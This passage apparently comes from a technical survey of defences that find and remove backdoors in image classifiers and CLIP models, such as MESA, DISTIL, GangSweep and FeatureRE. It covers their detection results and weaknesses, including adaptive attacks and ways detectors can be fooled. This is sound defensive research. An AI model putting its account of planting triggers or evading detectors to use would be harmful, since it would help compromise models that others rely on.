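Other evidence suggests that success rates around 60% can occur whatever the attacker planted. *Pick your Poison* found that Neural Cleanse can exceed that rate even for classes without a backdoor. The UNICORN experiments also include a broader search without the constraint on internal features. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, its inverted triggers succeeded on 55% to 71% of images for all eight attacks. The rate for the patch was only 68.08%, even though a patch is the easiest trigger to invert. Wang and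 colleagues say that without this constraint the search yields general transformations that are not specific to the planted backdoor.

Neural Cleanse may also have overfit the 100 images available here. If it reached its usual 99% success rate on them, that rate fell by more than a third on new images.

Detection results give a more direct answer because they include clean models. In the UNICORN tests, Neural Cleanse flagged 19 of 20 patch models, but only 2 of 20 models with the 1977 filter and 1 of 20 clean models, so it could barely distinguish the filter models from clean ones. The WaNet results are more mixed. Neural Cleanse flagged 8 of the 20 WaNet models. K-arm flagged 9 and no clean models, which is hard to attribute to chance. TABOR flagged 3 WaNet models and 3 clean ones. Some warping backdoors apparently leave a weakness that a patch search can detect, but each method missed more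 than half of them.

### The patch assumption in image-text models

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place matching pictures and captions close together in a shared space. To classify a picture, the user compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. An attacker can plant a backdoor that moves triggered images towards the description of the target class.

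Jindal and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP models in which the attacker had trained only a small added network and left both encoders unchanged. The adapted method scored 0.495 at separating 40 backdoored models from 10 clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It identified the target class in one of the ten WaNet models and two of the ten models with a blended trigger.

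CLIP-Inspector searches for one faint pattern added to the whole image and does not favour small areas. It identified the target class in eight of the ten WaNet models, even though a fixed added pattern, like a mask, cannot reproduce a warp. At least in these models, the mask search's preference for small patches seems to have hurt detection more than its inability to express the warp. A defender who only wants to know the target class may not need a search that can reproduce the trigger.

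CLIP can compare an image with any description, so InverTune does not search every class. Sun and colleagues first optimize a universal adversarial perturbation that makes the model misclassify images in general. They choose as the target the class whose share of the predictions rises most, then search for a mask and pattern that lead to it. In their example, the share of "mushroom", the true target, rose by 97.23 percentage points, while the next class rose by 2.13.

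In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that this first step can go wrong because the perturbation is a local patch. When they tested BadCLIP with "banana" as the target, InverTune's patch sent 76.34% of images to "banana", so InverTune identified the target correctly. When they replaced the attack's local trigger with one spread over the whole image and kept everything else the same, the patch sent 72.95% of images to "screen", and InverTune wrongly chose that class.

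Choosing the wrong class made the repair much less effective. The planted trigger worked on 93.77% of images before the defence and 72.62% afterwards. When Wang and colleagues supplied the correct class and changed nothing else, the figure after the defence fell to 3.45%. InverTune's mask-and-pattern search could therefore weaken a whole-image backdoor once it had the right class. InverTune also chose the wrong class for BadVision, an attack whose faint trigger also covers the whole image. It selected "maraca" instead of the target, "mushroom", and the planted trigger still worked on 55.70% of images after the defence.

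The GARD paper also tests whether a search must match a trigger's exact shape or only its kind. It adds either faint noise over the whole image or a patch at the centre, optimizes each without using the target class, and ranks 1,000 classes by how much their probability rises. For BadVision, which uses a whole-image trigger, the true target ranked first with the noise and 218th with the patch. For BadCLIP, which uses a patch, it ranked first with the patch and 147th with the noise. The successful patch was 32 pixels wide, while the planted one was 16 pixels wide and in a corner. The search had to use the same kind of change as the trigger, but a rough match was enough.

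The designers of a competing defence ran these tests. InverTune does not fail on every trigger that covers the whole image. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison on one version of CLIP, it reduced the success rate of a blended trigger from 99.86% to 1.98% and that of a sinusoidal trigger from 99.55% to 9.91%. Sun and colleagues report a reduction from 96.18% to 0.09% for WaNet, which the GARD comparison does not include.

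## Can a generative model recover a whole set of working triggers?

A trigger search can return a different trigger each time it starts from new random values, even on the same model. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, attributed this to the model generalizing from the attacker's trigger. They planted a single 3-by-3-pixel patch in a CIFAR-10 classifier and repeated the inversion with different random seeds. The inverted patches formed a continuous set in the space of all possible 3-by-3 patches, and many of them worked on more images than the planted patch did.

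The working triggers can also form separate clusters. A model backdoored with a black-and-white checkerboard also responded to the checkerboard with its colours swapped, and to some patterns partway between the two. Training the model to ignore a trigger from one cluster may therefore leave the planted trigger working if it is in another cluster.

Larger patches behave similarly. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, studied 30-by-30-pixel triggers on ImageNet photographs. They made each model less sensitive to small changes by putting a denoiser in front of it and averaging its predictions over noisy copies of an image. They then computed visible adversarial changes, which produced dense blotches of colour. A person cut a patch from a blotch, or made one in its colour, and pasted it onto other images. In one model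 with five classes, the best of these patches worked on 89.2% of images, compared with 72.6% for the planted trigger.

### How MESA learns a set of triggers

Qiao and colleagues wanted a generator, a neural network that turns each new draw of random noise into another working trigger. The usual tool at the time was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by comparing its output with real examples. Here the examples would be working triggers, but nobody has a collection of them, and even the attacker knows only one. Finding them by trial and error is impractical because a 3-by-3 colour patch has 27 values, each between 0 and 255, which gives about 10^65 possible patches.

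A defender can, however, test any particular patch by pasting it onto clean images and running the model. Let F(p) be the success rate of a patch *p*. The algorithm, called MESA (max-entropy staircase approximator), needs only F:

1. Choose several thresholds β for the success rate, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.
2. For each threshold, consider the set of all patches with F(p) > β. The set for 0.9 lies inside the set for 0.8, which lies inside the set for 0.5.
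3. Train one generator per threshold to produce patches from all over its set, as evenly as possible.
4. Use one of the generators, or draw from all of them in turn.

The word "staircase" refers to how the sets add up. Suppose there are ten thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0, and a patch succeeds on 73% of images. It belongs to the seven sets with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, and 7 out of 10 is close to its true success rate. With *N* thresholds, the error is at most about 1/N. Each generator therefore only has to learn where its set begins and ends, and combining the sets shows which regions hold the stronger triggers. In their experiments, Qiao and colleagues used only the three thresholds listed in step 1.

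To train the generator *G* for a threshold β, MESA minimises

L = max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α I

where *z* is random noise, *I* measures how varied the output is, and α sets how much variety counts. In place of the success rate, F here uses the probability that the model gives to the target class, because a gradient search cannot follow a simple count of successes. With β at 0.8, a patch that scores 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss. A patch that scores 0.85 adds nothing, and neither does one that scores 0.99, so the generator gains nothing by making a working patch stronger. It can lower the loss further only by producing more varied patches.

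Without the second term, the generator could turn all noise into one good patch. The natural measure of variety is entropy, which is highest when the output covers the whole set evenly, but entropy is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. MESA uses the mutual information between the noise and the patch instead, which is how much the patch reveals about the noise that produced it:

I(p; z) = h(p) − h(p | z)

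Here h(p) is the entropy of the patches and h(p | z) is the entropy that remains once the noise is known. The generator has no randomness of its own, so the noise fully determines the patch. Qiao and colleagues set h(p | z) to zero, which leaves I = h(p). This equality is exact for discrete values, but for continuous values the estimate is better read as a score for how varied the patches are.

A small additional network, *S*, estimates this quantity. It receives pairs of a patch and a noise vector and learns to give high scores to true pairs and low scores to mismatched ones. The estimate is

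I ≥ average of S over true pairs − log( average of e^S over mismatched pairs )

If the generator produced the same patch for every noise vector, true and mismatched pairs would look alike and the estimate would be zero. To raise the estimate, the generator must produce visibly different patches for different noise vectors.

The balance between the two terms matters. With β at 0.8 and α at 0, the patches bunched around a few points. With α at 10, they spread too widely and many no longer worked. Values of α between 0.1 and 1 gave good results.

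### What MESA recovered, and where it stops

There are 512 possible 3 by 3 patches if each pixel is either black or white. Qiao and colleagues grouped patches that differ only by rotation, reflection or swapped colours, took one from each group, and trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 model for each of the resulting 51 triggers.

MESA easily identified the target class. Its patches succeeded on more than 94.3% of images on average for the true target, and on less than 5.8% for any other class. Neural Cleanse can find successful triggers even for clean classes, so this gap is probably due largely to the tiny patch, which leaves little room to exploit a model's natural weaknesses.

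The researchers then used the generated patches for unlearning by fine-tuning each model on correctly labeled images that carried them. For comparison, they repeated this with a single inverted patch whose pixels they had optimized directly.

| Patches used for unlearning | Success rate of the planted trigger afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% to 99.8% |
| One inverted patch | 2.4% to 51.4% |
| Patches from MESA (β = 0.9) | 1.2% to 5.9% |

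MESA's average was 3.4%, close to the 2.4% that Qiao and colleagues reached by unlearning with the planted trigger itself. A single inverted patch sometimes worked as well, but the result depended on the trigger and the random start. Triggers with random colours gave similar results.

These tests favoured MESA, which was given 8,000 clean images, the trigger's size and the attacker's method of applying it, which was to overwrite a 3-by-3 block at a random position. A generator with 27 outputs cannot describe a filter or a warp. Qiao and colleagues suggest a larger generator that also produces a transparency value for each pixel. That would cover patches of unknown shape and blended overlays, but transparency works like a mask, so the generator still could not describe warps.

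MESA already has difficulty with larger patches. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter ran it on six ImageNet models with 30-by-30-pixel triggers, which have 2,700 values instead of 27. MESA's patches worked on 35.9% to 65.3% of images, compared with 59.0% to 94.0% for the planted triggers and 67.9% to 99.8% for the patches a person had cut out. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter designed a competing method, but their figures are plausible for a generator built for 27 values.

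### Noise-fed and image-fed generators

MESA's generator does not take the image to be altered as input. It turns each draw of noise into a patch that is the same for every image, so none of its patches is an input-dependent trigger, however many it generates.

A generator that takes the image as its input can. If it adds its output to the image, then

T(x) = x + G(x)

and G(x) can in principle be any change at all, including the one a warp makes. The same warp can brighten one row of pixels and darken another. A noise-fed generator cannot know which row it will meet, while an image-fed one can look at the row and respond accordingly.

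A generator that takes the image as input can also learn to compute a separate adversarial perturbation for each image, and such perturbations work on clean models too. Later methods therefore combine these generators, often U-Net networks, with limits on the model's internal features.

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019), from the same year as MESA, still feeds its generator noise, along with a class, so one network produces triggers for every class. The defender needs no clean images, because DeepInspect first creates substitutes by adjusting the pixels of an input until the model confidently assigns it to a given class. It then trains the generator to produce small triggers that work on at least 95% of these substitutes. Finally, it flags a class if its triggers are unusually small.

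This test separated clean from backdoored models on all five benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used. On a model with 2,622 classes it ran 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse, which searches each class separately, but it was slower on models with 10 or 43 classes. All the planted triggers were patches or watermarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can also learn working triggers for clean models, so detection depends only on the trigger's size. That may explain why DeepInspect did little better than guessing on filters and input-aware triggers when Wang and colleagues tested it.

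*GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) moved to a generator that takes a clean image and returns a perturbation to add to it. The loss favors small perturbations that make the class under test more probable than any other. The model under inspection stays fixed and supplies the training signal. Despite the "Gan" in the name, no second network learns to tell real triggers from generated ones.

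For each class, GangSweep then measures three properties of the perturbations:

- **Persistence** is the share of images that go to the class under test when they carry the perturbation made for another image of the same original class.
- **Shift variance** is how much the change in the model's outputs varies.
- **Shift distance** is how much the perturbation raises the model's highest output score, before the scores become probabilities.

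A backdoor should give high persistence, low variance and a large distance. GangSweep checks only classes with persistence above 90%, and flags those whose variance and distance stand out from those of the remaining classes.

GangSweep did well on trigger variations that Neural Cleanse handled badly. On traffic signs it found a 16-by-16-pixel logo and a faint logo stretched over the whole image, although at the faintest setting its anomaly index was 2.10, just above the threshold of 2. Reese and colleagues report that inversion is generally weak when one target class has several triggers. In tests with up to four corner patches, unlearning with GangSweep's perturbations cut the success rate of the planted triggers to below 1%.

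Zhu and colleagues did not test GangSweep on warps, filters or input-aware triggers. Its generator can express an input-dependent trigger, but its persistence rule tests for a universal one. Input-aware models learn to ignore a trigger made for another image, so even if the generator perfectly recovered the triggers of Nguyen and Tran's CIFAR-10 model, their persistence would be at most about 12%, and GangSweep would not flag the class.

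### How DISTIL searches with a diffusion model

All these generators start from random weights and learn about triggers only from the model under inspection. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model that other researchers had already trained on about 64 million images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until the result resembles its training images.

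Mirzaei and colleagues steer this process with the classifier. They choose a source class and a target class, start from noise, and apply 50 denoising steps. At step *k*, the diffusion model proposes an average for the next, slightly cleaner image. DISTIL shifts that average to

μ(x_k) + Σ ∇ log( f(target | x_k) / f(source | x_k) ) + λ η

where x_k is the current image, μ is the diffusion model's own proposal, and Σ is the spread of the random draw that follows. The middle term is the guidance. It follows the gradient that makes the target class more likely and the source class less likely. The last term, η, is fresh random noise with strength λ, and its purpose is to disrupt patterns that work only if every pixel has exactly the right value.

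DISTIL accepts the final picture as a candidate trigger if the classifier assigns it to the target class with high confidence, for example 95%. Otherwise it starts again, up to five times. To score a candidate δ, it adds δ to held-out images *x* of the source class and computes

score = average of [ f(target | x + δ) − f(source | x + δ) ]

If the altered images get an average probability of 0.8 for the target class and 0.1 for the source class, the score is 0.7. The model's overall score is the highest over all pairs of classes, and the target class in the highest-scoring pair is the suspected target.

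The paper's description of DISTIL as data-free applies only to the search, since scoring requires some clean images. DeepInspect had already searched without clean images in 2019, and *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes a detector that can start from pure-noise images and look for changes that strongly activate the model's neurons.

Trying every pair of source and target classes is slow for models with many classes. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, the one whose average features differ most from the target's. In Mirzaei and colleagues' tests on six rounds of TrojAI models, the faster version was 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points less accurate, although they say that it does not reduce accuracy.

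### Results on input-dependent triggers

Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on backdoored classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection, and on 100 clean models. The table gives detection accuracy for the three attacks whose triggers are least well described by a mask and pattern. BTI-DBF, Xu and colleagues' method, separates benign features from backdoor features.

| Dataset and planted trigger | DISTIL | BTI-DBF | Neural Cleanse |
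|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 93.2% | 79.2% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 84.4% | 86.8% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10, BppAttack | 88.7% | 76.4% | 62.5% |
| Traffic signs, input-aware | 91.3% | 79.1% | 51.9% |
| Traffic signs, WaNet | 86.0% | 88.2% | 63.3% |
| Traffic signs, BppAttack | 86.9% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, input-aware | 90.2% | 77.7% | 58.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 81.6% | 80.6% | 46.4% |
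| Tiny ImageNet, BppAttack | 83.7% | 82.3% | 64.5% |

DISTIL has a clear lead on input-aware triggers and none on warps. Both results are surprising because DISTIL, a noise-fed method, adds one fixed picture to every image of a source class and so cannot reproduce either kind of trigger. It must be finding some other weakness that these backdoored models have and clean models mostly lack.

DISTIL also identifies the target class less reliably than it detects the backdoor. On the traffic-sign models, which have 43 classes, it identified the correct target for 70% of input-aware models, 75% of WaNet models and 65% of BppAttack models. Neural Cleanse did so for 30%, 25% and 45%. The gap between detection and identification suggests that DISTIL flags some backdoored models because it finds a pattern that leads to a class the attacker did not choose.

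Unlearning with DISTIL's patterns on CIFAR-10 reduced the success rate of the planted trigger from 94.6% to 7.4% for the input-aware attack, from 85.7% to 10.5% for WaNet and from 99.8% to 9.0% for BppAttack. The WaNet result is weak evidence of successful inversion, because unlearning with Neural Cleanse's patches also reduced the success rate to 14.3%. The BppAttack result is stronger evidence, because that trigger still worked on 97.6% of images after unlearning with Neural Cleanse.

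### Does the generator keep adversarial perturbations out?

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that searching raw pixels tends to produce adversarial perturbations, which fool both clean and backdoored models. A diffusion model generates natural-looking images, so it should rarely produce such noise, and any pattern it finds should point to a shortcut the classifier learned in training.

The DISTIL paper tested this argument on TrojAI models by removing one component of the method at a time. The version without a diffusion model used clean images in its search, so the fair comparison is with the version of DISTIL that also used them. The table shows detection accuracy by competition round.

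| Search | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, with clean images | 74.5% | 73.0% | 65.2% | 64.9% | 60.5% | 57.4% |
| Diffusion model, with clean images | 84.5% | 83.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 86.0% | 83.9% |
| Diffusion model, no clean images | 83.1% | 82.9% | 79.5% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 80.4% |
| Diffusion model, no clean images or added noise | 81.9% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 81.6% | 76.9% |

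The diffusion model accounts for 10 to 26.5 percentage points, and the added noise for 1.2 to 4. The diffusion model does not need to be trained on images like the classifier's. TrojAI's classifiers sort artificial traffic signs, and a diffusion model trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms, buildings and similar scenes, lost between 3.3 and 8.7 points. The diffusion model seems to help by favoring smooth, picture-like patterns in general, not by encoding what triggers look like.

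These tests only partly support the argument. They measure accuracy, which counts both missed backdoors and false alarms, so they don't show that the diffusion model reduced false alarms. Mirzaei and colleagues also say that the TrojAI rounds mostly involve patch triggers, which a picture generator can draw. The pixel changes from a faint warp or from colour rounding look more like noise than like a picture, so a preference for realistic images would steer the search away from them. Patch triggers can also be found without that preference. K-arm, which searches raw pixels, beat DISTIL in rounds 0, 1 and 3, with accuracies of 91.3%, 90.0% and 82.0%.

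A picture generator also does not rule out the other common false alarm, a patch that resembles part of the target class, like Liu and colleagues' junco patch. A diffusion model steered towards "junco" can draw a junco, which the classifier would correctly recognise. DISTIL has to rely on its score to reject such a picture. This assumes that adding the picture to other images affects a clean model less than a real trigger affects a backdoored one.

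GangSweep's evidence for a similar claim has a different weakness. Zhu and colleagues show that their generator produces nearly the same trigger-like mark for two pictures of cars, while three standard adversarial attacks produce unrelated noise. But the attacks computed each perturbation for a single picture, whereas the generator had trained on many. The generator's marks could be similar because they had to work on many pictures, not because a generator made them. Neural Cleanse, which has no generator, also largely recovered a single corner patch in their tests.

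Requiring a small patch to work on pictures other than the one it came from separates patch triggers from ordinary perturbations quite well. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter asked volunteers with no experience of backdoors to build patches from the coloured blotches in TrojAI models, without using a generator. The volunteers' patches worked on 97% of images in backdoored models and 6% in clean ones.

Without such a requirement, a high success rate is weak evidence that a method has found the backdoor's triggers. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) used a standard adversarial attack to compute a separate perturbation for every image, aimed at the attacker's target class. When each pixel could change by at most 8 levels out of 255, the attack succeeded on 99.07% of images in a WaNet model and 22.34% in an input-aware one. With 32 levels allowed, it succeeded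 on 100% and 93.63%. They point out that such a perturbation may exploit the backdoor or an unrelated weakness, and that the success rate can't be used to tell which.

To tell the two apart, Abad and colleagues averaged the feature vectors of clean images and of the same images with the planted trigger, then took the direction from the clean average to the triggered one. In a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, moving the features of clean images 60% of the way along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%. They then searched for perturbations that both reach the target class and push the features in this direction. In the WaNet model, these perturbations worked on every image, although the planted warp worked on only 60.29%. But calculating the direction requires the planted trigger, so a defender would have to find the backdoor features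 some other way.

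## Can a trigger be found through the internal features it activates?

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang and colleagues, introduced FeatureRE (feature-space reverse-engineering). The method searches simultaneously for the backdoor features and a trigger that activates them, so the defender doesn't need to know either in advance. It relies on the idea that a trigger can change each image differently and still produce the same activations deep inside the network.

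### What triggered images have in common

A trigger works on any kind of picture, so Wang and colleagues conclude that some group of neurons must respond to it in the same way whatever else is in the picture. They call the backdoor features "orthogonal" to the benign ones, meaning that a change in one set does not affect the other.

To check this, they planted six kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10: patch, filter, WaNet, sinusoidal, input-aware and clean-label. A clean-label attack puts the trigger only on training images that already belong to the target class, so no label looks wrong. They then plotted the features from the last convolutional layer in three dimensions.

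The two horizontal axes came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, applied to clean images. For the vertical axis, they ranked neurons with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each part of a calculation contributes to the result, and kept the 3% that mattered most to the backdoor. With *m* as a mask that selects these neurons, *g* as the feature extractor and T(x) as the triggered image, the height of a point is

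z = ‖ m ⊙ g(T(x)) ‖

which is the length of the vector of selected activations. Most triggered images ended up at about the same height, in a flat sheet, and the clean images did not.

The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Two neurons with activations of 3 and 4 give a length of 5, and so do activations of 5 and 0, so equal heights do not prove equal activations. Wang and colleagues also used the planted trigger to choose the neurons, which makes a clear separation more likely.

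Other researchers have found that triggered images tend to form their own cluster in feature space. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links this to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue instead of the object in the picture. It cites the Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks as counterexamples.

### The backdoor subspace

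Let *a* be a feature vector. The mask *m* and pattern *t* now apply to features instead of pixels. Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor by the set

H = { a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t }

A vector belongs to H if it matches the pattern on every masked feature. Its other features can take any value, just as the pixels outside a trigger can.

H is an affine subspace, a flat set that need not pass through zero, defined by one linear equation for each masked feature. The paper calls it a hyperplane, but a hyperplane is defined by a single linear equation and has only one dimension fewer than the space around it. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 features. A mask over 5% of them fixes about 410 and leaves about 7,780 free.

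For example, suppose a layer has four neurons. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 respond to dogs, cats and ships respectively, and neuron 4 responds only to the trigger. The model's scores for "dog" and "cat" are the activations of neurons 1 and 2, and its score for "ship", the target class, is the sum of the activations of neurons 3 and 4.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
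| Clean dog | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Dog |
| Clean cat | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Cat |
| Triggered dog | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8.9 | Ship |
| Triggered cat | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9.1 | Ship |

The right mask is (0, 0, 0, 1). Neuron 4 averages 9 on the triggered images, so H contains every vector whose fourth value is 9. Setting the clean dog's fourth feature to 9 gives (5, 1, 0, 9), and "ship" then scores 9 while "dog" scores 5. After the same change to the clean cat's features, "ship" scores 10 and "cat" scores 6.

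### Searching images and features together

A defender could look for *m* and *t* directly, without producing any images, but the result would mean little because activations, unlike pixel values, have no natural range. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten makes the activations between them ten times larger without changing the model's output.

Large activations can also make a classifier predict almost any label. In ResNet-18, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so each feature adds to a class's score in proportion to its value. If a feature has a larger weight for "ship" than for any other class, a high enough value makes the model predict "ship" for every picture, even if the model is clean.

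FeatureRE therefore takes the pattern from images. A U-Net, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it at full size while passing fine detail across, turns each clean image *x* into an altered image T(x). The pattern *t* is the average of the masked features over these altered images. With *h* as the classification head and *c* as the class under test, the search solves

minimise over T and m:  L( h( (1 − m) ⊙ g(x) + m ⊙ t ), c ),  where t = average of m ⊙ g(T(x))

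It does so under three limits:

| Limit | What it restricts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Image limit | Mean squared difference between the altered and the original image | 0.15 |
| Spread limit | Standard deviation of the masked features across altered images | 0.25 |
| Mask limit | Share of features in the mask | 5% |

The image limit applies after preprocessing, which rescales pixel values to between 0 and 1, subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. A limit of 0.15 therefore allows either a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255 at every pixel or a change of 128 levels at about 24 of the 1,024 pixels. Unlike the mask penalty in Neural Cleanse, the limit does not favour small patches over faint changes to the whole picture.

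The spread limit implements the idea behind H. In the four-neuron example, neuron 4 has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the two triggered images, which is within the limit. Neuron 1 has values of 4 and 1, a standard deviation of 1.5, so a mask that selected it would break the limit.

### How the search runs

FeatureRE works through pairs of source and target class, which lets it look for all-to-all backdoors as well. Each iteration has five steps:

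1. Take a batch of clean images from the source class, by default 128, and compute their features.
2. Pass the images through the U-Net, compute the features of the altered images, and average the masked ones to get *t*.
3. Put *t* into the clean features in place of the masked values, and compute how far the classification head is from choosing the target class.
4. Add a penalty if the altered images exceed the image limit or the spread limit, then adjust the U-Net's weights to reduce the total.
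5. Compute the classification loss again, add a penalty if the mask exceeds the mask limit, then adjust the mask.

The search repeats these steps for up to 400 epochs per pair and, like Neural Cleanse, adjusts the penalty weights along the way. A scheduler borrowed from K-arm gives more time to the most promising pairs.

At the end, FeatureRE puts the pattern into the features of clean images. If the head assigns more than 80% of these images to the target class, FeatureRE reports a backdoor for that pair. One such pair is enough to flag the model, but a filter borrowed from other work first tries to discard patterns that nobody planted.

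The output is a mask, a feature pattern and a U-Net that produces altered images. A defender can also use the mask to disable the backdoor by flipping the sign of the masked activations.

### Detection results

Wang and colleagues gave FeatureRE ten clean images per class. The table shows how many models it flagged.

| Dataset | Planted trigger | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Detection accuracy |
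|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Filter | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sinusoidal | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, all-to-all | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-label | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 85% |
| Handwritten digits | WaNet | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 90% |
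| Traffic signs | WaNet | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ISSBA | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 90% |

This is a large improvement for the filter, WaNet and input-aware models on CIFAR-10, where the older searches scored between 50% and 83%. The clean-label result is the lowest, perhaps because the trigger appears during training only alongside the target class's own features.

The ISSBA figure comes from ten models, so each model changes it by ten percentage points. Nine correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to nearly 100%.

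The choice of layer matters. Wang and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 models at five different convolutional layers and repeated the search.

| Planted trigger | 9th layer | 11th | 13th | 15th | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Filter | 88% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| WaNet | 85% | 88% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Input-aware | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Average | 86.50% | 87.75% | 89.50% | 94.00% | 94.75% |

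Accuracy on patches peaks at the 13th layer, while accuracy on input-aware triggers keeps rising until the last layer. One would expect this if a network needs more layers to turn many different-looking triggers into one common signal, but the rise from 85% to 95% is only four models out of 40.

Wang and colleagues argue that the features of a backdoor that works well must be separate from the benign features by the last convolutional layer, because otherwise the model would lose accuracy on clean or triggered images. Their adaptive attack trains a model to mix the two kinds of features. This lowers accuracy on both clean and triggered images, but it also makes detection much less reliable.

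The search also needs enough clean images. In tests on input-aware models with 1 to 100 images per class, accuracy stayed at about 95% with more than ten images but dropped markedly with fewer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may overfit when there are too few images.

### Do all backdoors fit this picture?

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argue in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* that a hyperplane can capture a backdoor that succeeds almost every time. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) restates this to mean that the network implements the backdoor with an affine map, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant.

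To test how linear real backdoors are, Zhang and colleagues selected the neurons most responsible for each one, added random noise to their inputs, and scored how well a linear formula predicted the change in each layer's output, with 1 being a perfect fit. They also measured the angle between the weight changes that training on clean images would make and those that training on triggered images would make. They treat about 70° as close to perpendicular. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs of training.

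| Attack | Linearity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.99 | 79° |
| Input-aware | 0.99 | 71° |
| WaNet | 0.82 | 65° |
| Instagram filter | 0.82 | 62° |
| DFST | 0.79 | 64° |
| Sinusoidal | 0.77 | 72° |
| Composite | 0.68 | 43° |
| No backdoor | 0.47 | 42° |

FeatureRE assumes that certain activations barely vary between triggered images, which neither number measures. Still, the results suggest that input-aware triggers, which are among the most varied in pixels, become very regular inside the network. Filters and warps seem less regular, and FeatureRE missed slightly more of them. The sinusoidal attack is an exception, since it scored lower than either but FeatureRE missed none of its models.

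WaNet's lower score seems to come more from how its models are trained than from warping itself. When Zhang and colleagues planted the same kind of warp by ordinary poisoning, without training the model to ignore similar warps, linearity was between 0.93 and 0.95. Neural Cleanse also detected those models, with anomaly indices of 2.35 to 6.08, compared with 0.81 for the full WaNet attack.

The composite attack is the hardest case for the theory. Its trigger is a combination of ordinary things, such as two particular people in the same photograph, so the features that activate the backdoor are benign features. The angle for this attack is almost the same as in a model without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues did not test FeatureRE on it.

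### A pattern can pass the test without a working trigger

FeatureRE's 80% test replaces the masked features of clean images with an average. There may be no image that produces the resulting combination of features, and the test does not check whether the altered images themselves are classified as the target class.

Suppose, in the four-neuron model, the U-Net alters the dog picture so that neuron 4 rises to 9 but neuron 1 also rises, from 5 to 12. The model still labels the picture "dog", by 12 to 9. But the test uses neuron 1's clean value of 5, so "ship" wins by 9 to 5 and the test counts this as a success. Training does not correct this, because the U-Net affects the classification loss only through the average *t*. A defender could check for this by running the altered images through the whole model, but the published algorithm has no such step.

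The test may also succeed on a clean model. In EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of internal features that makes a model confuse two classes when the features of one are copied into the other. In a clean TrojAI model with two similar classes, the search narrowed all the features down to a few. They also found that suppressing the strong features of the source class is often enough to change the label, without adding features of the target class. They did not measure how often 5% of the features would be enough, and they copied values from real pictures, which FeatureRE does not do.

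The image limit helps with this. Without neuron 4, the model in the example is clean, and the U-Net would try to raise neuron 3, the ship neuron, instead. If it can raise that neuron only to 2 within the limit, the dog and cat pictures keep their labels and the model correctly passes as clean. If it can reach 7, both pictures are classified as "ship" and FeatureRE reports a backdoor that nobody planted. Like any generator that takes an image as input, a U-Net can learn to produce adversarial perturbations, and a typical change of 20 levels is ample for this. Abad and colleagues limited their weaker perturbations to 8 levels.

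The spread limit rules out averages that no altered image comes near. If neuron 3 were 0 for the altered dog and 14 for the altered cat, the average would again be 7, but the standard deviation would also be 7, far over the limit. The limit can't rule out a U-Net that raises neuron 3 to about 7 in every picture. It is also a fixed number, but activations have no fixed scale. Dividing the activations by 100, and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 to compensate, would reduce the standard deviation from 7 to 0.07, which is within the limit.

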